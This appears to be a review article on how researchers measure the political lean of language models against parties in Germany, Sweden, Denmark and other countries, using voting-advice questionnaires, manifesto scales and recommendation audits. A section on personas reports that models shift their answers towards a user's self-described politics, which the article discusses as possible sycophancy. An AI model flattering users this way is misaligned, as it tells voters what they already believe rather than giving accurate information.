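# The political lean of language models outside United States politics

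## What it means to say that a model leans when there are more than two parties

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. They usually answer political questions, so researchers have tried to find out whether the answers lean to one side, and which one. Most have used American questions and a scale with Democrats at one end and Republicans at the other. Fewer studies compare models with the parties, voters and parliaments of other countries, or compare Chinese models with the positions of the Chinese state.

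A model leans politically if its answers, over many questions, fall closer to one part of a reference group than to the rest. Whether it leans, and in which direction, therefore depends on the reference group. Researchers have used political parties, samples of voters, members of a parliament and, in work on Chinese models, a government. Suppose a model's answers put it at 4 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). With the same answers, it leans left compared with a parliament whose median member is at 5, but slightly right compared with an electorate whose median voter is at 3.5.

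Before Sweden's parliamentary election in autumn 2026, researchers had six models (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Mistral) write about 107 issues in Swedish politics. They used 77 kinds of writing task, from analyses to opinion pieces and social media posts. They sorted the roughly 148,000 texts into positive, negative and neutral, and compared them with the positions the parties had taken in the campaign. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the models favoured no single party and mostly ended up towards the middle of the Swedish parties. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the exception, and deviated on migration, crime and gender.

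This middle position does not establish that GPT is moderate, because GPT mostly produced balanced texts. A model that keeps declining to take a side will land near the centre of almost any party system, even if its answers would not look moderate when it did take one. The centre here is also that of Sweden's parties in one campaign, which may not be the centre elsewhere.

### Why an American scale does not travel

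A Democrat–Republican scale might score the typical Democratic answer to each question as −1 and the typical Republican answer as +1, then average the scores. Suppose the two questions are whether to make unemployment benefits more generous and whether to reduce immigration. Someone who says yes to both gets (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, and someone who says no to both gets (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Both are placed at the exact centre of the scale, although they disagree on both questions.

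The Danish Social Democrats have for years combined a large welfare state with strict immigration rules, so a pattern of answers that counts as moderate in the United States is partisan in Denmark. Tax-funded health care for everyone divides American parties but hardly divides Danish ones, so support for it marks a model as left-wing in the United States and tells a researcher almost nothing in Denmark. Some disputes barely exist in the United States. One of the issues in the study from Chalmers University of Technology was whether to nationalise schools, which in Sweden means moving responsibility for them from the municipalities back to the central state. The problem grows with the number of parties. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) counts 15 in the Netherlands, and a model's position on a line between two American parties cannot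 show which of those 15 it is close to.

Political scientists deal with part of this by splitting the scale in two. The economic left-right axis covers taxes, welfare and the state's role in the economy. The cultural GAL-TAN axis runs from green, alternative and libertarian positions to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones. The person who wants higher benefits and less immigration is then on the economic left and towards the TAN end, far from the person who wants neither. "Left-right axis" without "economic" means a single scale for ordering parties or respondents overall, which hides more in some countries than in others.

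### Voting advice applications

Voters in countries with many parties face the same difficulty as the researchers, and a tool to help them has existed since the 1980s. A voting advice application is an online questionnaire that compares a voter's answers with those of parties or candidates. Garzia, Marschall and colleagues (2026), in *Voting Advice Applications*, give "The state should provide stronger financial support to the unemployed" as a typical statement. The user agrees or disagrees with a few dozen such statements, and the application returns a ranked list of parties. The ranking is usually based on an agreement score, a percentage for each party, but the formula varies between applications.

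A census in September 2025 found that these tools had appeared in more than 80 countries, up from 43 in the 2016 census. The Dutch StemWijzer had 6,500 users in its first online edition in 1998 and, by Garzia and colleagues' count, over 9 million in 2023. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat was used around 26 million times during the 2025 federal election.

Counting how often voting advice applications are used overstates the number of users, because many voters fill in the same questionnaire twice or try several. *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2026) instead uses national election surveys, which ask respondents whether they used one. The data cover 48 elections in 15 countries. In the most recent elections, the share who had used one ranged from 20% in Switzerland to 68% in Finland, both in 2023, and Finnish turnout that year was only 72.6%. Use rises with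 the number of parties, which makes sense if people turn to these tools because the choice is hard.

A voting advice application is close to a ready-made test for a language model, because its statements concern current disputes in the country and the parties' own answers are on record. Coverage is uneven, however. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Voting Advice Applications*, a list by country, has only ISideWith, a privately run site, for Algeria and for Argentina, so a researcher who wants to compare a model with Argentine parties has less to start from than a colleague in Germany. Studies that compare a model with an application's users, instead of with the parties, have a different problem. Those users are younger and better educated than the electorate, and they sit slightly to its left. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva estimate that people at the far left are about 4 percentage points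 more likely to use an application than people at the far right. This small gap would make a model look a little less left-wing than a comparison with all voters would.

### How researchers measure a lean

Questionnaire matching gives a model the statements from a voting advice application and computes how closely its answers match each party's. Placement on party scales locates the model's answers or texts on measures that political scientists built for parties, such as expert ratings and coded manifestos. Some researchers show the model a bill or referendum proposal that legislators or citizens actually voted on and ask how it would vote. A recommendation audit asks a chatbot which party to vote for and counts the parties it names. Researchers also ask models, mostly Chinese ones, about a state's official positions to test for state-aligned answers, which repeat the government's line or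 withhold what the government suppresses.

A model's measured lean depends partly on which version the researcher tests. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that can only continue a text. Post-training on example answers and on human or automated ratings then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. A lean could enter at either stage.

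A model's lean also depends on the prompt language and on refusals, in which the model declines to answer or take a position. In a Spanish study, Ferran Lalueza, Cristina Aced and Víctor Gil wrote 61 questions of the form "which party should I vote for if my main concern is housing?" and put each of them to five assistants in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, for a total of 1,220 queries. They collected the replies from 9 to 11 January 2026. *Can AI decide how I vote?*, an account of the study from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, reports that ChatGPT recommended a party in 43.2% of cases and Grok in 35.8%, while Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot refused more than 90% of the time.

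Because the models refuse so often, a party's share of the recommendations is based on fewer than half of the queries for ChatGPT and fewer than a tenth for Gemini. A researcher can drop the refusals, count them as neutral, or rephrase the question until the model answers, and the same model can show a different lean depending on that choice.

### Opinion, recommendation and accuracy

People who talk about a chatbot's bias may mean the opinions it states, the party it recommends, or mistakes in how it describes the parties. These can differ, as the first two did in Denmark. Researchers there found that the models' own answers to political questions cluster near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. In a second experiment, they built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a voting advice application and asked chatbots to recommend parties to these voters. The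 University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

The models over-recommend Liberal Alliance, which wants lower taxes and a smaller state and is far from the Social Democrats on the economic axis. They do not over-recommend either of the two parties closest to their own answers. A preference for parties with similar views cannot by itself explain this result, and nobody could have predicted the recommendations from the models' stated opinions.

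Accuracy is also separate from lean, because factual errors can mislead a voter without favouring anyone. The British think tank Demos tested five AI services before the Scottish election of May 2026 and found factual errors in 34.1% of the replies. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* lists a wrong election date, wrong advice about voter ID and a candidate who did not exist among the errors.

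Other errors do fall unevenly on the parties and can easily be mistaken for a political preference. For Hungary's 2026 election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe wrote five voter profiles, one from the positions of each party with a national list, and submitted them repeatedly to ChatGPT and Gemini. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* reports that ChatGPT failed to recommend the opposition party Tisza in 90% of the tests with a detailed profile written to match Tisza. The two chatbots recognised the views of Fidesz, a much older party, far more consistently. Tisza rose to prominence only after 2024, and 96% of the two chatbots' replies named at least one party that was not on the ballot, which suggests that their information was out of date. The researchers found no sign of deliberate engineering and suggested gaps in the training data, among other causes.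 Such gaps seem a likelier explanation than hostility to the opposition, although the advice would have been equally bad for a Tisza voter in either case.

A model that gets the facts right can still misplace a party. Erikson points to early research in which chatbots stated parties' positions on issues fairly reliably but were much less consistent at matching positions to ideologies.

### How many voters ask a chatbot

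These leanings matter in practice mainly because people ask chatbots about elections. Survey estimates of how many people do so range from about 5% to 65%, largely because the surveys measure different things.

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 British general election and found that 32% of chatbot users had used chatbots to look for political information, which it equates to 13% of eligible voters. In a 2026 poll for Demos, one in five respondents had used an AI service to find out about that May's local and devolved elections (Lepper, 2026). Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* gives the sample as 2,005 adults and the dates as 30 April to 6 May. The two surveys asked different questions, so the increase from 13% to 20% is only a rough measure of growth. Sayeh Yousefi, Ben Tappin and Jens Koed Madsen surveyed more than 2,000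 UK adults and also found evidence that more people are turning to AI for political information, according to LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026).

Fewer people go on to ask how they should vote. Luxton, Balogh and colleagues (2026), in *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, surveyed Scottish voters in the week before the election of 7 May 2026. Of all respondents, 7% had used a chatbot to help them decide, and 71% had never used one for anything to do with the election. Among those aged 16 to 24, 13% had used one to help them decide. Erikson cites a figure of nearly 5% for voters in the United Kingdom before the May elections, with one in seven open to the idea. Dutch figures measure intention rather than use. In AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), a survey of 1,220 people before the election of October 2025, 10% said they were likely to ask a chatbot for advice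 on parties, candidates or issues. AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, extrapolates this to 1.8 million citizens, which looks too high because it is a tenth of the whole population, including children.

Chatbots still reach far fewer people than voting advice applications, which reach more than half of adults in the Netherlands and Scandinavia, and not everyone who consults a chatbot changes their vote. Still, 7% is not a trivial share when parties finish close together. The University of Strathclyde's *More than one in 10 voters under 25 used AI* notes that the election left Labour and Reform UK tied for second place in a fragmented parliament.

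In March 2026 Brazil's Superior Electoral Tribunal banned chatbots from giving any voting advice. Erikson thinks this goes too far, because chatbots can adjust to a person's level of knowledge, whereas voting advice applications attract people who already follow politics. The claim about applications is well supported. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva find that a university education raises the likelihood of using one by about 20 percentage points over primary schooling. The claim about chatbots has less support. Luxton and Balogh also surveyed 5,113 people in Britain, Denmark and Germany, and mitk.am's Armenian-language report *Եվրոպացի ընտրողները ընտրությունների վերաբերյալ տեղեկատվություն ստանալու համար դիմում են արհեստական բանականությանը* (2026) gives their results. Of those aged 18 to 24, 65% had used a chatbot for at least one political purpose, against 15% of those aged 65 and over. But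 the people who did so tended to be engaged in politics already and to trust traditional media, so for now chatbots seem to reach a younger part of much the same public as the applications do.

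## Voting advice questionnaires: matching a model's answers to national parties

In January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jochen Hartmann, Jasper Schwenzow and Maximilian Witte published *The Political Ideology of Conversational AI*, which compared the chatbot's responses to statements from German and Dutch voting advice applications with those of the parties. For Germany, they entered the responses into the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2021 federal election and found that ChatGPT agreed most with left-wing and green parties. Later researchers have repeated the procedure with other models, elections and prompts.

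The researcher starts with all the statements that a voting advice application published for one election. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education, has 38 per election, each a short sentence such as "Germany should continue to provide military support to Ukraine". The parties answer the statements in advance with "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". The researcher then gives the model the same statements one at a time and tells it to choose one of the three answers.

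Chatbots often decline to give an opinion, so researchers use tricks to get one. Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024), in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, placed the words "My opinion in one word:" after the marker that ends the user's message, so the model continued as if it had already begun to answer. Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools*, had to tell DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, to assume the role of a voter. Without that instruction, it replied that, as an AI, it was neutral and could not give personal opinions.

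The researcher next converts each reply into one of the three answers and decides how to handle refusals. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, most researchers ask every question several times. They then calculate an agreement score for each party and rank the parties by it.

### The agreement score

The Wahl-O-Mat gives 2 points when the user and the party give the same answer, 1 point when only one of them is neutral, and 0 points when one agrees and the other disagrees. The agreement score is the total divided by the maximum possible. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) took the formula for *Large Means Left* from the script on the Wahl-O-Mat's web page. With "agree" coded as 0, "neutral" as 1 and "disagree" as 2, the score is the average of 1 − |*a* − *b*|/2 over all statements, where *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the party's.

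Suppose a model answers four statements with agree, disagree, agree and neutral:

| Statement | Model | Party A | Points | Party B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agree | agree | 2 | disagree | 0 |
| 2 | disagree | disagree | 2 | disagree | 2 |
| 3 | agree | neutral | 1 | agree | 2 |
| 4 | neutral | neutral | 2 | agree | 1 |
| Total | | | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |

Users of the Wahl-O-Mat can also mark a statement as important, which doubles both the points a party earns on it and the maximum points available for it. If the first statement counts double in this example, party A rises to 9 of 10 (90%) and party B falls to 5 of 10 (50%). Most researchers leave the weights out. Dormuth and colleagues asked the models which statements to weight, so their scores are not quite comparable with those from the other studies.

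### What a random respondent scores

A respondent who picks answers at random would score nearly as high as Party B's 62.5%. When a party agrees or disagrees with a statement, the three possible answers earn 2, 1 and 0 points, so a random answer averages 1 point out of 2, or 50%. When the party is neutral, the answers earn 1, 2 and 1 points, and the average rises to 67%. A respondent who always answers "neutral" gets 50% against a party that is never neutral, and more against one that sometimes is.

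A score of 75% is halfway between chance and full agreement. A score well under 50% means that the model contradicts the party more often than it agrees with it. If the party takes a firm position on every question, the share of identical answers minus the share of opposite ones equals twice the score minus 100%. This difference is 50 percentage points at a score of 75% and −44 points at 28%. Dormuth and colleagues misdescribe their measure when they write that their models aligned with the right-wing AfD "only 28% of the time", because the score includes half points and so isn't the share of questions on which the model and the party agreed.

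Some researchers count only identical answers. Random answers would then match a party's about one third of the time, and a model that always answers "neutral" would score close to zero against a party that takes a side on most statements. The same answers can score very differently under this exact matching and under the Wahl-O-Mat rule. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores for six commercial models tested in January 2025. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 scored between 51% and 57% with each of six parties, from the Left to the AfD, under the Wahl-O-Mat rule, and between 4% and 14% under exact matching.

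The two scores together show how often a model gave the same answer as a party, an adjacent one or the opposite one. The share of adjacent answers is twice the difference between the scores. For Claude 2.1 and the AfD this is 2 × (51.2 − 4.2) = 94%, so the model was neutral nearly all the time and its apparent balance is weak evidence of its views. The newer Claude 3 Sonnet was also mostly neutral, but by the same arithmetic it contradicted the AfD on about 14% of statements and the Greens on almost none. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed or disagreed with statements far more often, contradicting the AfD on about half of them and the Greens on 9%.

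### Scores with German parties

All the German studies found the lowest agreement with the AfD and the highest with some party on the left. The Greens and the Left are to the left of the Social Democrats (SPD) on most questions, and the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) are the main party of the centre-right. The scores for different models cannot be compared without looking at the scoring rule:

| Study | Model and prompt language, where relevant | Chance level | Greens | SPD | Left | CDU/CSU | AfD |
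|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batzner and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50% | 75.8 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 49.8 | 34.6 |
| Dormuth and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50% | 79.6 | 75.3 | 80.7 | 47.5 | 26.9 |
| Dormuth and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | 50% | 84.8 | 86.3 | 77.5 | 45.2 | 25.4 |
| Batzner and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 33% | 52.7 | 52.6 | 47.5 | 36.1 | 27.4 |
| Kurtulus and Kruspe | GPT-3.5, German | 33% | 84 | 76 | 66 | 45 | 26 |
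| Kurtulus and Kruspe | GPT-3.5, English | 33% | 58 | 55 | 58 | 26 | 11 |

Dormuth and colleagues tested their models in the eight days after the Wahl-O-Mat for the February 2025 federal election went online, asking each model about the 38 statements five times. Average agreement across GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and a smaller relative of DeepSeek R1 was 79% with the Greens, 77% with the SPD and 76% with the Left, compared with 47% with the CDU and 28% with the AfD. The smaller model is Meta's Llama further trained on R1's output, so it is only partly Chinese.

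The models' answers agreed with the CDU's positions about as much as a random respondent's would. They consistently disagreed with the AfD's positions, but not with those of the centre-right. Agreement with BSW, which combines left-wing economic policies with strict limits on immigration, was 63%, higher than with the CDU but lower than with parties that are left-wing on both issues. One would expect BSW to fall there if the models lean towards both the economic left and the GAL end of the cultural axis.

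The ranking of the three parties on the left is much less certain. GPT-4o's score for the Left varied between runs with a standard deviation of 11.8 percentage points, so the Left's lead of about one point over the Greens is too small to be meaningful.

In the 2025 workshop paper *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe used the same 38 statements and asked each question 100 times. They counted only exact matches and treated refusals as mismatches. They tested deepseek-chat, grok-3-mini and GPT-3.5, which was already an old model by then. In German, deepseek-chat matched the SPD on 71% of statements and the AfD on 26%. They tested Grok only in English. It matched the Greens on 66% of statements, more than either of the other models did in that language, and the AfD on 11%.

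xAI's leadership had said it wanted to make Grok less "woke", and this questionnaire gives no sign that it had succeeded with grok-3-mini. A later result with a different method points the other way. Fratzscher (2026), in *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, reports that SuperGrok rated the AfD the best future government on nearly half of his economic and social indicators, relying mostly on the AfD's own material.

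GPT-3.5's three rows in the table, all under exact matching, show how much a score can depend on the test. The model matched the Greens on 53% of statements in Batzner and colleagues' test and on 84% in Kurtulus and Kruspe's German test, while its match with the AfD stayed at about 26–27%. The tests used statements from different elections and different prompts, so the two effects can't be separated. The lean is in the same direction in both, but quoting one of these percentages as a property of GPT-3.5 claims too much.

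### Model size and prompt language

Rettenberger and colleagues tested five openly available models on the 38 statements for the June 2024 European election. In German, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 88.2% agreement with the Greens and 21.1% with the AfD. The much smaller Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B did not exceed 75% with any party. Newer models have long since replaced these, but the results raised the question of whether larger models lean further left.

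Exler and colleagues matched the answers of Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, DeepSeek R1, and S1, an inexpensive American reasoning model, to German parties for the 2025 federal election. To turn each model's agreement scores into a single position, they gave the five parties of the new Bundestag imaginary seats in proportion to their scores and assigned each party a value from left to right: −1 for the Left, −0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the CDU/CSU and 1 for the AfD. The model's position was the average value over all seats. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were on average 9% left of the centre, those with 32 billion 14%, and the largest 22%.

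These numbers look small because even a party that the model matches no better than chance gets a good share of the seats. The same formula puts the average scores from Dormuth and colleagues 20% to the left, although those scores include 76% for the Left and only 28% for the AfD. The Greens' value of 0 also makes a model that agrees only with them look centrist. These problems make comparisons with the real parliament misleading too, since voters give their party vote to one party instead of spreading it over all five. The paper's comparison also seems to contain a mistake, because Exler and colleagues put the elected Bundestag 37% to the right, but the seats the five parties won (64, 120, 85, 208 and 152, in the order above) give about 21%.

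The size effect may partly reflect how often models answer "neutral". Neutral answers pull every score towards 50%, and so move the model's position towards the centre. In the 2024 study, Llama 3 70B never chose "neutral", whereas Llama 2 7B chose it so consistently in English that the Wahl-O-Mat could not produce a result.

Batzner and colleagues' data suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Cohere's Command contradicted the Greens on about 35% of statements, and its more powerful successor, Command R+, on about 22%, although Command R+ gave slightly more adjacent answers. Its agreement with the Greens rose because it changed sides on some statements, not because it became less neutral. But Command R+ is also newer, and Exler and colleagues found that Llama 3 was on average 3 percentage points further left than Llama 2 at the same size. With so few models, it is hard to separate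 the effect of size from that of a later training recipe.

The evidence on prompt language is less consistent. Rettenberger and colleagues found more neutral answers in English. A year later Exler and colleagues, a group that includes the whole earlier team, mostly found more neutral answers in German. S1 gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English, while DeepSeek R1 did the reverse. The average position was 13.5% left in German and 15.0% left in English.

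Kurtulus and Kruspe found that GPT-3.5 and deepseek-chat scored higher with every party, including the AfD, in German than in English. A move to the left or right is unlikely to raise every score, so the models probably gave fewer neutral answers in German. The language seems to affect how readily a model takes a side more than it affects the order of the parties, though the effect on taking sides depends on the model and the prompt.

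Exler and colleagues also conclude that a model's country of origin makes no difference, because DeepSeek R1 and S1 had similar scores. This comparison cannot support the conclusion, because S1 and the 32-billion-parameter version of R1 are both built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An American team adapted Qwen to make S1.

### What the models know about the parties

A model can give the same answers as a party without being able to identify that party's positions. Batzner and colleagues tested for both, with a larger set of questions than anyone else in Germany. GermanPartiesQA combines 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements, from ten state elections and one federal election between 2021 and 2023, with the parties' official answers. The researchers asked the models for their own answers and also whether a given party would answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral", counting only exact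 matches.

GPT-4o was best at stating the parties' positions and Command was worst, but all six models had trouble, particularly with the SPD and the CDU/CSU, the two large centre parties. One plausible reason is that a model can infer the answers of the AfD or the Left from their general outlook, whereas centre parties are less predictable because they mix positions. The models' trouble with the SPD also makes it unlikely that they agree with the party because they have learned its programme and repeat it. GPT-4o's agreement with the SPD was 71%, yet the SPD was one of the parties whose positions it stated least accurately.

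Language models can misstate party positions even when they have access to the manifestos. Before the 2025 election, Dormuth and colleagues examined Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, two German services in which a language model looks up passages from the manifestos before it answers. They asked both services how five parties stood on the Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements. Wahl.Chat's answers differed from the parties' own in 25% of cases, mostly because one side was neutral. In about 6%, it gave the opposite of the party's position. For instance, it reported that the liberal FDP might oppose new heating systems that run entirely on fossil fuels, although the FDP's Wahl-O-Mat answer was that they should stay legal. WAHLWEISE's answers differed from the parties' own in 54% of cases.

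### Playing a politician

A model may adjust its answers to please a user who mentions their politics, a behavior AI researchers call sycophancy. They usually test for it by adding a self-description to the prompt. In May 2024, Batzner and colleagues did this using descriptions of the leaders of Germany's parliamentary groups. When the prompt began "I am Friedrich Merz" and gave his party, year of birth and profession, GPT-3.5's agreement with the CDU/CSU rose from 54.7% to 63.4%.

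Batzner and colleagues then changed "I am" to "You are", so that the model would play the politician. The score rose to 67.8%, and for most of the other leaders the scores from the two versions were even closer. In the "You are" version, the user has not revealed any opinion for the model to flatter, yet the answers shift in the same direction and by a similar amount. They therefore prefer the term "steerability", meaning that the model moves towards the positions of whatever persona the prompt contains.

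This is a good argument against reading every such shift as flattery, but it does not rule flattery out, because two different mechanisms could produce similar answers. It is also unusual for a user to introduce themselves as a famous politician, and a model may well treat this as a request to role-play. It might react differently to an ordinary voter who mentions being a conservative farmer. Whichever mechanism is responsible, the practical result for that voter is that the chatbot's answers move closer to what they already think.

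Models differ a lot in how far a persona shifts their answers. In the tests of January 2025, a CDU/CSU persona raised agreement with that party by over 24% for GPT-4o, over 12% for Command R+ and just over 2% for Claude 3 Sonnet. A model's original lean also remains visible under the persona. When GPT-3.5 played Alice Weidel, the AfD's co-leader, it agreed more with the CDU/CSU and the FDP (64% each) than with the AfD (56%). On Character.ai, a site where users talk to chatbots of real or invented personalities, the most popular Weidel chatbot reached only 58% agreement with her party, compared with 50% for a random respondent.

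### Objections to the method

Kurtulus and Kruspe's German test has only 38 statements, so each is worth 2.6 percentage points. GPT-3.5's lead of 8 points for the Greens over the SPD therefore amounts to three statements. If the statements were a random sample of German political disputes, a score of 75% would have a standard error of up to 7 points. Asking each question 100 times does not reduce this error, because it only measures more precisely how the model answers the same 38 questions. Using the 418 statements in GermanPartiesQA reduces the error to about 2 points, and GPT-4o's scores are still above 70% for all three parties on the left and below 35% for the AfD. However, many of these statements concern state politics, such as whether shops in Bavaria should stay open after 8 p.m.

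Voting advice applications also choose statements that divide the parties, because a statement that all parties support does not help anyone choose between them. This leaves out what the parties agree on, so disagreement looks larger than it would over politics as a whole. The scores support the conclusion that GPT-4o is closer to the Greens than to the AfD, but not that it rejects most of what the AfD stands for. A difference in percentages between two countries also doesn't show that it agrees less with one country's right than with the other's.

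People with incompatible views can also give the same answer. One statement in 2025 was that abortions in the first three months should remain exempt from punishment only after counselling, which is the current German rule. Someone who wants abortion fully legalised and someone who wants it banned would both disagree. Kurtulus and Kruspe think that the models' answers to this statement follow American debates more than German ones, and attribute this to English-language training data. That is possible, but they did not test it, and we cannot tell from the answer alone which debate influenced it.

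The SPD, the Greens and the Left give many of the same answers, so a model that matches one of them will usually match the others, and high scores for all three are largely the same finding. Kurtulus and Kruspe used the 38 answers from each party and model to place them on a two-dimensional map. The three parties were close together, and the models were nearby but in a separate area.

Seat calculations can exaggerate a model's apparent lean, because a political group receives more seats when more of its parties are in the questionnaire. Rettenberger and colleagues distributed the 720 seats of the European Parliament in proportion to the models' average agreement with 14 German parties, and the group of the Greens and their allies received 280. But five of the 14 parties belong wholly or partly to that group, so a respondent with no preference would have given it between 230 and 260 seats.

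Language models may also tend to say "agree" whatever the statement. In English, Mistral 7B rejected none of the 38 statements in 2024, and its agreement with most parties was 60–70%. This tendency could look like a political lean if most statements expressed left-wing positions. But the 2025 questionnaire includes positions from both sides, such as a general speed limit on motorways, which the left typically supports, and a return to nuclear power, which the right typically supports. A habit of agreeing would therefore raise scores on both sides, so it does not easily explain a 50-point gap between the Greens and the AfD. A stricter test is to ask every question again with the statement reversed.

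The most serious doubt concerns the forced answers. DeepSeek V3 agreed 85% with the Greens after Dormuth and colleagues told it to act as a voter. If they had recorded its first reply, which was that it was neutral, it would have scored about 50% with every party that takes firm positions. The available options matter too. When Dormuth and colleagues asked WAHLWEISE about the parties' positions without a "neutral" option, it switched to "disagree" in 99 of 190 combinations of party and statement, 84 of which it had previously called neutral.

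Researchers who use the method can reply that the lean keeps its direction under quite different ways of forcing an answer, and that it also appears outside Germany. In the Danish study, the models' own answers were also near parties of the centre-left and left. However, voters usually ask a chatbot to explain a proposal or compare parties, and rarely to agree or disagree in one word. The questionnaire does not measure whether the lean affects those longer answers.

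## Manifestos, parliamentary votes and expert scales: placing models where parties are placed

An agreement score shows which party a model's answers resemble, but it does not place the model on a scale. Political scientists have long needed such placements for parties, and *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) names expert surveys and the hand coding of party documents as the field's two dominant methods. Both are expensive, and new results appear only every few years.

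The Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES) asks political scientists to place the parties of a country they know on scales from 0 to 10. *Machine Learning and Statistical Approaches to Measuring Similarity of Political Parties* (2023) lists the main scales as overall ideological stance, economic issues, and social and cultural values (the GAL-TAN axis). The survey began in 1999 with 143 parties in 14 West European countries and had grown to 268 parties by 2019. Its latest wave is from 2024.

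The Manifesto Project works from what parties write. Its coders split each manifesto into quasi-sentences, which are statements that can stand alone, and *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) notes that each one receives exactly one label, such as "market regulation". The project's left-right score, RILE, treats 13 of the categories as right-wing and 13 as left-wing. It is the percentage of the manifesto in the right-wing categories minus the percentage in the left-wing ones:

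RILE = *R* − *L*

A manifesto with 30% right-wing and 18% left-wing statements scores +12 on a scale from −100 to +100. If chapters on neutral subjects doubled its length, the shares would fall to 15% and 9% and the score to +6, although the party's positions had not changed. A logarithmic variant avoids this by using the ratio of the two counts, ln((*R* + 0.5)/(*L* + 0.5)), where *R* and *L* are the numbers of right-wing and left-wing quasi-sentences. With 300 right-wing and 180 left-wing statements, the result is 0.51 regardless of the amount of neutral text. The added 0.5 keeps the formula defined when one count is zero.

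### Comparing models with manifestos

Studies that compute a RILE score for model-written text are hard to find. The Swedish study classified its models' texts as positive or negative, not by manifesto category.

RILE would not suit such texts well, because it measures how much space a party gives to each subject, and when a chatbot writes an essay, the user has already chosen the subject. Its categories also don't match what people usually mean by a model's lean. Environmental protection counts as neither left nor right, so a model that wrote like a Green manifesto could score close to zero. Chatbots often praise both human rights, which RILE counts as right-wing, and democracy, which it counts as left-wing.

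In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measure how well language models predict different parties' texts. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability gives a value in bits. A text with a probability of 1/8 has a value of 3 bits, and a less probable text has a higher value. They computed this for manifestos since 2018 and speeches in national parliaments since 2022, using ten models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. They first matched the parties' texts for length, because longer texts are easier to predict per character.

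Five party families were ranked in each of ten languages, with 4 points for the most predictable and 0 for the least. Equal treatment would give every family an average of 2. Social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3 points, depending on the model. Conservatives came second with 2.4 to 3.1, ahead of liberals and the parties to the left of the social democrats. Nationalist and radical-right parties averaged 0.4 to 0.8.

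Conservatives do better than the socialist left, which one would not expect from a left-right lean. The order looks more like an advantage for large, long-established parties, whose language is probably common in the training data. The Portuguese results are also mixed. All ten models gave the lowest probability to the manifesto text of Chega, a far-right party. In parliamentary speeches, however, seven of the ten gave the lowest probability to Livre, a left-wing green party, while the Communists were among the two most predictable parties for every model. The radical-left Bloco de Esquerda is usually in the middle in Lerner and Yvon's figures for speeches, although they write that it had some of the worst results.

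A text can be improbable because of its names, insults or style, so a low probability isn't the same as disagreement. The method does show that models handle some parties' language less well. Lerner and Yvon also found that models translated texts less accurately for parties whose texts were less predictable.

### Models that place parties

A much larger literature uses models to place parties rather than to place the models themselves. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) give a model one sentence of a manifesto at a time and ask it to place the sentence on a scale from 0 to 100. They average the scores to get the manifesto's position, leaving out sentences that the model labels as having no political content. For 18 British manifestos and 36 European Parliament speeches in ten languages, the best models' placements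 correlated above 0.90 with those of human coders.

The usual test of a model's placements is their correlation with those of human coders, but a high correlation reveals little about the model's own lean. If a model placed every text 10 points too far to the right, the correlation would not change. A model that treated its own left-wing position as the centre would make this kind of error.

Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping (A)Ideology*, gave GPT-3.5 only the names of two European parties, asked which was more right-wing, and repeated this for many pairs. They turned the answers into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each party a score *s* such that the probability of party *i* being named as more right-wing than party *j* is 1/(1 + e^(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ)). The scores matched experts' ratings more closely than they matched the parties' manifestos. Di Leo and colleagues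 conclude that GPT-3.5's answers reflect a party's reputation rather than the content of its policies.

If that is right, models should do worst with parties that are little known or whose reputation is out of date. This would fit ChatGPT's failure to recommend Tisza, the new Hungarian party. The earlier comparisons used GPT-3.5, an old model. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeated them for European elections from 1979 to 2019. JEV, a commercial model released in September 2026, came closer to human placements than GPT-3.5 had, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did about as well as JEV.

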